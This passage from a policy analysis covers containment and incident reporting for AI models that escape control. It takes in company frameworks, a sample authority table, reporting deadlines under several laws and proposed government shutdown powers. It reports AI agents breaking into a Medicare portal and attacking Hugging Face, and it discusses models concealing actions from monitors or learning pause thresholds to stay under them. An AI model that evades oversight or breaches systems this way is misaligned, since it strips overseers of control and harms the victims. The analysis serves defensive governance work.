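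When a release committee cannot agree, the model stays unreleased and the risk to outsiders does not grow. But if the same committee is deciding on containment, delay is reckless because the model keeps running. Release committees can also wait for more tests and read long reports, so their members learn to value thoroughness, which would make them too slow in the first hour of an escape.

Many of the models that most need a containment plan will also never come before a release committee. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a November 2026 Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most capable internal models could be released safely. One option under debate was to keep future models for internal use only. This would prevent misuse by customers, but the models would still run on the company's servers, perhaps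 with access to its code and weights. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

In August 2026, OpenAI delayed the public release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities and paused internal deployments that did not meet new security standards, according to the Center for AI Safety. Unlike the delay, which affected future customers, the pause took the model away from people who were already using it. A plan needs to state who can order such a pause even when nobody has proposed a release.

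The decision to release a model can help a company prepare for containment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public account of how it complies with AI safety laws, requires staff to document why a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions "under which the justification may no longer hold". A planner could make each of those conditions a trigger for containment. When executives approve the release, they would also approve what the engineer on duty may do if the condition occurs.

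### What OpenAI's framework settles

The same framework summarises an AI Safety Incident Response Plan but does not reproduce it. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then use the plan to decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams investigate and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents". Afterwards, the company works on the root causes and may hold a retrospective.

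That covers most of the incident cycle, but the framework does not identify who may order containment. It also gives no deadline for the decision, no list of actions the response teams may take without approval, and no rule about restarting. The unpublished plan may cover all of this. The framework does list seven people or groups who may propose changes to it, including the chief information security officer and the general counsel.

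OpenAI's governance framework mentions the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, mainly in connection with release. The group's recommendations inform the decision to accept a model's remaining risk, and outside experts may help it judge a proposed deployment. For more on roles, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix on "deployment governance" in its older Preparedness Framework. The governance framework gives the group no part in responding to an incident. The group might usefully advise on restarting, when there is time for a careful review.

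The framework also overlaps with OpenAI's separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. An escaped model would probably activate both, since the incident would involve a misbehaving AI system and a loss of confidential files. Each team might then assume that the other was leading, which could slow the response. A sentence naming the lead for such incidents would fix this, and the unpublished documents may contain one.

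Legal responsibilities also overlap between two OpenAI companies. One is responsible for complying with California's law, and the other, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union. The Irish company's directors oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes. An emergency stop should not require both companies to agree, but a restart might affect the legal duties of both.

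The risk tiers in OpenAI's framework rate what a model can do, not how severe an incident is. The highest tier for loss of control describes a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", and a model could reach it without misbehaving. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. They could still help a company decide how much authority to delegate, because it has less time to seek approval when the model is good at evading countermeasures.

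### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all four of these companies among twelve developers that had published safety policies by 2025. The policies grew out of the if-then commitments described earlier, so they mainly cover what a company must do before it trains or releases a more capable model.

In the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest of the AI developers' safety frameworks, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and they informed the board. Version 3, from February 2026, relies more on periodic risk reports. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, review the response when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability. Both arrangements suit a decision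 that takes weeks, but neither would put anyone on call overnight. Later versions of either framework may divide the decisions differently.

Meta's policy includes provisions on loss of control, which the Future of Life Institute counts among the industry's constructive attempts. But the institute's panel judged all such attempts "entirely inadequate", and no company scored above C- for existential safety, the part of its index that covers the most extreme risks. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the overall ranking and received a failing grade.

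Those grades cover far more than incident response, so they are only indirect evidence about containment. A more specific assessment appeared in August 2026.

### The Guidelight assessment

Guidelight AI Standards, which promotes safe practices in developing advanced AI, assessed how ready Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI were to contain a model that resists human control. It defines a containment plan as a protocol prepared in advance for when someone detects a model trying to get around human control. According to Inc. Russia, the protocol specifies which access rights the company will revoke, who may keep working with the model and on what terms, and when the company must shut the model down completely.

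This definition includes a trigger and a set of actions, and it partly addresses who has authority. It raises the question of who may keep using a model under suspicion, which most discussions of shutdown leave out. Engineers investigating the model will often need to run it, but without a rule about access, any team with an urgent project may claim to be investigating. The definition does not explicitly require the company to name who orders containment.

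The assessors used only public material and scored the companies on six priority practices from Guidelight's own standard, according to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026). The practices include logging and monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, pausing them after a rise in flagged behaviour, and having independent parties check the controls.

OpenAI received the highest score, 3 out of 5. It had repeatedly paused work, including internal deployment and training, after safety incidents, and it had described steps it must complete before restarting. However, it had not published a formal plan for future incidents. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest on whether they had published a containment plan. Anthropic scored low partly because its August 2026 risk report did not mention restricting a model's deployment as a possible response to a misalignment incident, in which a model pursues aims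 its developer did not intend.

Anthropic scored low with Guidelight but ranked first, with a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's index. The index covers safety practices generally, whereas Guidelight was looking for evidence of one kind of preparation. A company that does a great deal to prevent an escape can still score low with Guidelight if it publishes very little about what it would do afterwards.

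OpenAI's score is harder to interpret. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, links the improvement in its rating to the attack on Hugging Face, after which the company disclosed more about how it isolates misbehaving models. OpenAI therefore gained credit partly because it had to explain its response to a serious public failure. A competitor that had never had such an incident, or had never disclosed one, would have had less to show. Past pauses are good evidence that a company is able and willing to stop its systems, but weaker evidence that it had decided beforehand who would give the order.

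### How the companies replied

OpenAI gave the most informative answer. A spokesperson said the company has a process for restricting a model's permissions, suspending its work, limiting its distribution or taking it offline completely. The spokesperson said the company has used this process. These actions cover most of the range in the previous section, from narrow to wide. The spokesperson did not say who may start the process or how long it takes.

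Anthropic's spokesperson said that if the company detected a model trying to get around human control, it would assess the risk to decide whether containment was appropriate. That might mean a ten-minute check by the person on duty, which would be sensible for a minor violation. If it means a formal assessment while the agents keep running, the assessment comes too early, because containment usually has to begin before anyone understands the cause. Anthropic could clarify this by stating what happens to the agents during the assessment.

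Google told reporters that the Guidelight report did not reflect all of its safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one and pointed to its existing system for assessing AI risks. Inc. Russia's coverage includes no reply from xAI.

### Does "not published" mean "not prepared"?

Guidelight's results show how much outsiders can verify. Assodigitale notes that a company without public documents may still have internal measures. OpenAI's framework, for example, describes a response plan that the company keeps private.

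How much an observer should infer from a missing document depends on how often prepared companies publish. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all developers have a good containment plan and that 40% of those with a plan publish it. Among the developers that have published nothing, the share with a plan is then

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%.

If a company published no plan, an observer's estimate of the chance that it is prepared would fall from 50% to 37.5%, which is a small change. If 90% of prepared companies published their plans, the estimate would fall to 9%. Companies seldom publish their detailed security procedures, so the smaller drop is probably closer to the truth. For now, the lack of a published plan is weak evidence that a company is unprepared.

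Companies have some good reasons for keeping the details of their plans secret. A thief could learn from a published plan which thresholds trigger an alarm, or which employee to impersonate to cancel a shutdown. A model might also learn the plan, by finding it online during a task or from its training data. If it knew that the company pauses work after the third flagged action, it could stop after the second.

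Companies also have a legal reason to be vague. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, told reporters that a company could face lawsuits for false advertising if it made very specific public promises about containment and then broke them. Her explanation is plausible, and it suggests that lawyers will tend to replace "within one hour" with "as appropriate", which is much less useful to the engineer on duty. A company can avoid the problem by keeping a precise internal plan and publishing an accurate but more general summary.

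The legal argument is also getting weaker as laws require disclosure. California already requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have to publish something, so they are left to decide how much detail to include.

Customers have a practical reason to want that detail. A bank that relies on a model has to know whether its supplier could withdraw it without warning, and needs a replacement ready if so. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026) points out that no public standard establishes who is accountable for the response when an AI company's agent breaks out. It advises corporate customers to ask their suppliers for a published incident-response plan for agents and whether an independent party investigates failures.

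Publication also makes it harder for a company to weaken its plan unnoticed. The Future of Life Institute could criticise companies for weakening their commitments because the earlier versions were public. If a company quietly changed an internal rule so that only the chief executive could stop a training run, outsiders would have no earlier version to compare it with. They also can't rely on companies to report every failure of a secret plan. *OpenAI Says This Is When and How It Will Announce New Model* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its disclosures of model misbehaviour had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" for most of its history.

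Publishing a plan doesn't prove a company is ready. The Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety", because some companies' conduct differs from their reassuring public messages. A well-written plan may name an engineer whose account no longer has permission to stop anything. Only a test would reveal that, and outsiders would learn more from test results than from the plan itself.

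The arguments for secrecy apply most strongly to alarm thresholds, decoys and the names of staff, which should stay confidential. A company gives an attacker almost no help by confirming that it has a plan and disclosing which roles may order a stop at any hour, which roles must approve a restart, and when it last tested the procedure. It could show the rest to independent auditors under a confidentiality agreement. By this standard, Google and Meta have no convincing reason to refuse to say whether they have a plan, even though they have good reasons not to publish one in full.

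### A sample authority table

The following table illustrates how a company might assign authority for the four sample tiers, using the actions from the previous section. No company has adopted it, and its time limits are invented. The "three officers" are the chief executive, the head of security and the head of safety, each with a named deputy.

| Tier | Who may act at once, and how | Who reviews the action, and when | Who may approve a restart |
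|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Near miss | Software or the on-call engineer ends the run and closes the unapproved route | The head of security, by the next working day | The head of security |
| 2. Breakout or suspected copy | Software ends the flagged runs; the on-call engineer pauses similar agents, revokes their credentials and closes their network access | The head of security or the head of safety, within one hour | Both of them, in writing |
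| 3. One confirmed copy outside | Any one of the three officers halts everything that can read the weights; the on-call engineer does so if none of them answers within fifteen minutes | All three officers, within two hours; the board's safety committee, the same day | All three officers, in writing, after independent auditors have confirmed the checks |
| 4. Confirmed copies on several outside hosts | As in Tier 3; any one of the three officers may also order a full shutdown | All three officers, every few hours; the board's safety committee, within four hours | The board's safety committee, on the written recommendation of all three officers and the auditors |

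The fifteen-minute rule in Tier 3 covers the 3% of nights in the earlier example when none of the three officers would answer. It lets an engineer interrupt service to the company's customers, because the servers that handle their requests also read the weights. A company that finds this unacceptable should add more senior staff to the on-call rota.

The engineer cannot order a full shutdown, even in Tier 4, because a shutdown would do little to stop copies on other people's machines. She should instead have advance permission to ask a cloud company to freeze an account, since this can stop a copy and does the developer almost no harm.

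## Reporting an incident, to whom and how fast

When an engineer asks a cloud company to freeze an account, that request is also the first report of the incident. The plan has to specify whom the developer tells next, because many of the people who can limit the damage work for other organizations, and some of them won't know that anything has happened.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, distinguishes incident response from incident reporting and information sharing in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for NIST's May workshop. In these terms, the call to the cloud company counts as part of incident response. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority within a fixed period, and information sharing means a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and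 civil society. A developer could file every report on time while the copy kept running, and the slides warn against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

### Whom to tell, and in what order

The order below would suit a suspected or confirmed copy outside the developer's network. The times are invented.

1. Computing providers, within minutes. The company that hosts the copy can freeze it, and the developer's own cloud provider may have records of where the weights went.
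2. Affected outside parties, within hours. They may not know that an agent entered their systems, and only they can close the weakness it used or cancel the credentials it took.
3. Security agencies, on the same day, and the police if somebody may have committed a crime. They can warn other likely targets and reach foreign hosts that ignore a developer's email.
4. Regulators, by the shortest legal deadline that might apply. They can check the developer's account and see whether several companies have the same problem.
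5. Other developers, within two days. They may use the same sandbox software, with the same hole in it.
6. The public, once the details no longer help an attacker. Customers may need to change supplier, and voters and legislators can't judge the risk from incidents they never hear about.

The order reflects how soon each recipient can reduce the harm. If somebody is in immediate physical danger, the emergency services come first.

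Developers should count more organisations as affected than the obvious victim. According to National Law Review, the October key practices from US agencies ask developers to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. The agencies also want developers to give the victims' responders timelines and transcripts. A victim's own logs may show what the agent did on its network but not what the agent was looking for. Knowing what it was looking for helps responders work out where else to search.

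Lawyers may object to handing over transcripts. National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that they keep their legal protections. A developer can probably keep those protections and still share the raw record quickly if it keeps its lawyers' analysis private.

ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification, and the Mitiga executive in TechRadar advises companies to put such terms in their contracts with every supplier of agents. These terms are sensible for customers, but they don't help an organisation that has no contract with the developer and is involved only because an agent tried to read its website.

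### What the law requires

Three sets of rules matter most for a large developer. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has applied since August 2025 to companies that signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI is a full signatory.

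| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Theft of or tampering with weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | As amended in 2026, closely follows California's list | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; death; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach, including weights leaving the developer |
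| Does an escape without harm qualify? | Only if it involved deception of that kind | Only if it involved deception of that kind | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
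| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable police or public-safety body | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

A developer's lawyers should check the New York column again before relying on it. The legislature rewrote the law after passing it, and no company has yet had to report under it. The original bill required developers to report an "escape" of model weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, even if no one was injured. The amendments moved the law closer to California's, which made compliance simpler for companies but left New York less likely to receive early notice of an escape.

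The EU's AI Act still requires a company that has not signed the EU code to report serious incidents "without undue delay". That phrase sets no specific deadline, so such a company might as well use the code's deadlines in its own plan.

If a developer's agent breaks into another organisation's systems, none of these rules requires the developer to tell that organisation, although other laws, such as those on personal data, sometimes do. A developer could therefore meet every deadline in the table without the victim learning of the break-in.

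### One copy on a rented server

Suppose that at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer confirms that files on a rented server match the weights of a model it sells in Europe and the United States. The copy has been running for some hours. Nobody is hurt, and the cloud company freezes the account that afternoon.

In Europe, the incident would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which would require the developer to file a first report by Saturday 6 March. If the cloud company had sent its warning on the previous Friday, a regulator might argue that the developer was aware of the breach from that day, which would bring the deadline forward to Wednesday. If the model were unreleased and only the developer's staff used it, the duty to report would be less clear.

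In California, whether a report is due depends on how the weights got out. If a thief took them, no report is due, because nobody has died or been injured. If an AI agent copied them out during ordinary work and hid the transfer from the developer's monitors, the deception clause may apply, and the developer would have until Tuesday 16 March to report. In New York, on the same facts, it would have until noon on Thursday 4 March.

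The clause also requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk of one incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Engineers and lawyers could take longer than 72 hours to agree on whether the evidence meets that standard. Two companies with identical evidence might reach opposite conclusions in good faith, so only one would report.

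If the copy has reached a hospital's network by Monday evening, California's 24-hour rule may now apply because of the risk to patients. But the developer may not know about the hospital, since the evidence is on the cloud company's machine.

A developer could thus have to report an escape to the EU within a week but never have to report it to California. It can avoid most of the argument over what each law requires by preparing one short notice and sending it to all three authorities by the earliest deadline. Its lawyers may worry about admitting to something the law does not cover, but the developer can say in the notice that it is reporting as a precaution.

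*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a rule that would cover this situation more directly. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model is safe enough. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident. If the developer had claimed that nobody could copy the weights out, a copy on a rented server would disprove the claim, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. But the proposal ties the case to public release, so it would not cover a model that the company keeps for internal use.

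The Vanguard USA mentions a narrower proposal, a Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

### Voluntary routes

The last three of the ten key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover reporting to affected parties (Practice 8), government (Practice 9) and the public (Practice 10).

Under Practice 9, developers first meet their legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They can then volunteer details of control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. National Law Review reports that the agencies want these reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. The agencies could then tell whether other companies' agents are likely to do the same. Practice 9 is the only US government route described here that clearly covers near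 misses, which none of the laws in the table requires anyone to report.

If the developer in the rented-server case doesn't yet know whether an AI agent or a thief copied the weights out, it should tell both CISA and the specialist centres, and correct its report later.

According to The Vanguard USA, Practice 10 calls for making details public as early as feasible, "where appropriate." That qualifier leaves the developer a lot of discretion.

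CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook describes how government, industry and foreign partners can share information about AI threats to help protect critical infrastructure. It would be well suited to reports of stolen weights or an attack on a power company, but less suited to reports of an agent that sends unauthorised messages without attacking anything.

Developers can alert one another through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members share information on model weaknesses, threats such as attempts to gain access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An escape might yield information in all three categories, though an agent's uninstructed behaviour isn't a separate category. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, so telling other members doesn't fulfil any duty a developer has to report to a regulator.

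The Forum also warns that information-sharing schemes can trigger reporting duties by accident. An engineer's message to colleagues at another company might be used to prove when her employer became aware of an incident. If lawyers respond by requiring approval for every message, other developers will hear about a shared weakness too late. Such a message poses less risk to a company that has already decided to report by the earliest plausible deadline.

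OpenAI added its own voluntary reporting route in September 2026. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers cases in which models behave in ways the company did not intend. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports targets of six business days for a case that is ready and twelve for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including any that may require notice to an outside party, have no fixed date. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face would have been treated as a complex case. An escaped copy surely would be too, so the framework has no deadline for the incidents that matter most to outsiders.

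How a company reports an incident can depend on how it classifies the incident. OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The company treated this as another example of misalignment, like those it had already shared, and did not follow the security playbook it used for Hugging Face. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leaders knew about the posts for weeks before the public did. It adds that the incident does not fit cleanly into any of the EU code's categories, because there was no obvious breach and no measurable harm. The incident could well count as a control incident under the later US definition, since the agencies list unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example.

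### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

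| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
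| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, tell the national signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

TechRadar and others put the delay before notification at 84 days, counting from the US date of the breach (18 June) to the Australian date of the email (10 September). The delay was 83 days if both dates are given in the same time zone, whether US or Australian.

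No legal deadline would have started running in the first 54 of those days, because the laws count from discovery or awareness. OpenAI found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face led it to review old training and test runs. Such deadlines don't push a company to read its logs, which is one more reason for its own deadlines to run from the first logged evidence, as recommended in the section on triggers.

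The next 29 days are harder to excuse. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August, the EU code's five-day limit on 17 August and California's fifteen-day limit on 27 August. OpenAI took two weeks longer than the longest of these. The limits are only points of comparison, since no law in the table would have required a report to Canberra and the breach injured nobody.

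In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but that he now thought it "better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Nobody had called a minister, he said, because staff saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). OpenAI had already apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

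The choice of address added several more days to the delay. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. The signals intelligence agency learned of the incident on the afternoon of 15 September from Services Australia, not OpenAI. The portal stayed online for five and a half days after the email arrived. A telephone call to both agencies might have prevented most of that delay.

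Government reporting channels can fail even when the sender tries repeatedly. Earlier in 2026, a researcher found keys to CISA's own cloud accounts in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the exposed keys from a journalist's question, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). CISA and its allies now tell software vendors to keep security reports separate from customer support and to acknowledge them within a stated time, ideally two or three business days. That is adequate for a flaw that nobody has used yet, but if an agent is already inside a network, the developer should keep calling until a person answers.

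The Australian case also shows that a victim may need the notice to learn of a breach. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

OpenAI's incident reports show other long gaps, but these are between discovering a case and publishing it, not between discovering it and telling a victim. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI published six cases on 16 September. It had discovered several of them on 25 May, one on 9 July and one on 9 August, which makes the gaps 114, 69 and 38 days. In one of the May cases, a model used somebody's exposed access key without permission, and that information was already useful to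 the key's owner in May.

Practice seems to have improved quickly since then. OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time, and Kwon told the inquiry that the company had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This is one case, and the company reported it while under intense scrutiny, but it suggests that the earlier delay came from slow detection and a decision to wait, both of which a company can change.

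### Early and partial, or late and complete

Early reports are often wrong, and a wrong report can do harm. In August, OpenAI might not have been able to rule out access to patients' records. Saying so would have alarmed a country where a breach at a private health insurer had exposed the data of 9.7 million people four years earlier. The Forum advises governments against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. This is reasonable, because officials who receive many reports that are only half understood will learn to ignore them.

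But the extra month saved the Australian agency little work. OpenAI sent a fairly detailed email explaining that the model had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password, had read some program files and settings, and had apparently not reached personal information. Services Australia still spent days confirming the weakness, then searched its logs to check that OpenAI's account was complete. It could have started both jobs in August. Until the portal went offline, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

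The formula from the discussion of alarms also applies to warnings. If checking a private notice costs the recipient $10,000 in staff time, and a notice about a real incident prevents $1 million in damage, the notice is worth sending when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1%. The hypothetical alarm that was right 8% of the time is well above that threshold. At the base rate in Anthropic's review, the same alarm would be right only 0.4% of the time, so the developer should run a second check before contacting anybody.

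A public announcement needs stronger evidence because far more people act on it and a correction reaches only some of them. It may also reveal a weakness before the victim has fixed it. The victim may want silence even after the repair. One Australian official planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about Medicare "without mutual agreement", which would have given the government a veto. A fairer rule would let the victim ask for time to repair its systems, with an end date agreed at the start.

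Staged reporting removes much of the conflict between speed and accuracy. The EU code already works this way, with a first report, updates while the incident is open and a final report at the end. A one-page first notice can cover what the developer has observed, what it only suspects, what the recipient should check now, whom to call at any hour, and when the next update will come. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, so a developer should prepare a template for the notice in advance.

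The plan should also forbid early statements such as "We have found no evidence that data was taken," because readers can't tell whether investigators have searched everything or barely begun. The first notice should instead say which logs the developer has examined and how far back they go.

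## Government plans and the power to order a shutdown

If an official reads a developer's first notice and decides that the developer is doing too little, her power to order the model shut down depends on the jurisdiction. In most places, she would have to rely on a law written for wars, floods, exports or ordinary cyberattacks.

The first reason to give her that power is that the company would bear only part of the loss from an escape. In the earlier example, it would bear $20 million of a $500 million loss. If it counted only its own money, it would never pay $100 million for a full shutdown, even if it were certain the alarm was real. Real companies also fear lawsuits and lost customers, which narrows the gap between their own losses and the total but probably doesn't close it.

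As far as is publicly known, none of the five jurisdictions in this table has a plan written specifically for an escaped model.

| | Nearest thing to a plan | Who would probably lead | Who can order a stop now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary incident guidance | No single agency | Nobody under a law written for AI; the Commerce Department can restrict foreigners' access | Homeland Security could order a shutdown |
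| California | Incident reports to the state | Office of Emergency Services | Nobody under a law written for AI | The state could order an immediate shutdown |
| European Union | A general plan for cyber crises | The AI Office for models, national authorities for data centres | The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market; national authorities can instruct data centres | The main power is already law |
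| United Kingdom | General emergency planning | A Cabinet committee under the prime minister | Ministers, through emergency regulations | Wider rules for data centres |
| China | A national emergency plan that mentions AI | The State Council and the internet regulator | Regulators can suspend a public AI service | A detailed plan for AI would still have to be written |

### Federal guidance in the United States

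The incident-response part of the 2025 AI Action Plan mostly concerns teams that already exist. Besides assigning work to NIST, it directed CISA to revise the government's cyber incident playbooks so that an agency's security chief would consult its chief AI officer. It also encouraged agencies and companies to share information about weaknesses in AI systems. The plan gave nobody the power to stop a private company's model, and the key practices of October 2026 are voluntary.

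It is also unclear who would lead the response. A 2016 presidential directive assigned the FBI to investigate serious cyberattacks and Homeland Security to help the victims. These roles fit a case with an attacker and a victim, but a developer whose own agent has escaped is neither in the usual sense.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new House caucus on AI safety that plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction. Its members would use their contacts to find out what happened and inform Congress's response, but they could not issue orders.

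### The export order of June 2026

A US government directive under an export law has already led a company to take models offline. On 12 June 2026, the government directed Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

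CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) says that the directive did not order a general shutdown. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the directive, issued by letter, required Anthropic to get a licence before sharing the models with a foreign national. It relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. A company that can't quickly tell which customers are foreign has to stop serving everyone to comply with such an order.

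Two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed some "trusted" US organisations access to Mythos 5, and it lifted the controls on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to the commerce secretary's letter, as reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). These commitments may give the government earlier warning of an escape, but they don't authorise it to order a shutdown.

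Lawyers also doubt that the statute covers models at all. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog criticizes the letter for controlling the models themselves without identifying any controlled information they would reveal. The government had previously interpreted the rules to mean that potential access to outputs that don't yet exist is not a release of technology. The essay also finds it unlikely that Commerce could have put the models on its list of controlled items, because the category for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration had announced in 2025 that it would rescind.

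The episode shows that a government letter can cut off customers' access to a model within hours. The letter would have done much less against a breakout, because Anthropic's American staff could have kept running agents inside the company without breaching an order about foreigners.

Other federal powers are no better suited to ordering a shutdown. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions, but only to meet a threat that comes largely from abroad. It might apply if a foreign government stole the model's weights, but it would be hard to apply to an agent that copied itself from one American server to another. The Defense Production Act helps the president get goods and services produced, so using it to make a company stop producing something would invite a lawsuit.

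### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create the missing power to order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Large developers would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the model down. The secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order them to use it. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would have no switch of its own, so the company would carry out every order.

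Before giving an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any one of these is enough, provided it happened outside structured testing:

- something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
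- the model concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The last item could let the government act before any copy of the model has left the developer's control, and before state reporting laws would require the company to report anything.

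An order must be proportionate, and the bill includes milder steps than shutdown, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving a service to an earlier version. The bill's term "deployment corrections" comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who used it for the same idea in 2023. The company must also preserve the weights and operating records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied, which federal inspectors then check.

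If the secretary issued an order at noon on a Monday, the company would have until noon on Wednesday to ask her to reconsider. She would have five more days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiration date for an order and no conditions for lifting one.

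After notice and a hearing, a company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than this from a model would lose less money by paying the fine than by obeying a permanent shutdown. However, few executives would want to defend that choice in court, where the attorney general could seek to have the order enforced.

### Which escapes the bill would miss

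In *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. The attack began inside a structured test, and the bill excludes what happens in such tests. The bill also applies to companies that offer AI technology to others, and OpenAI had not released the model involved.

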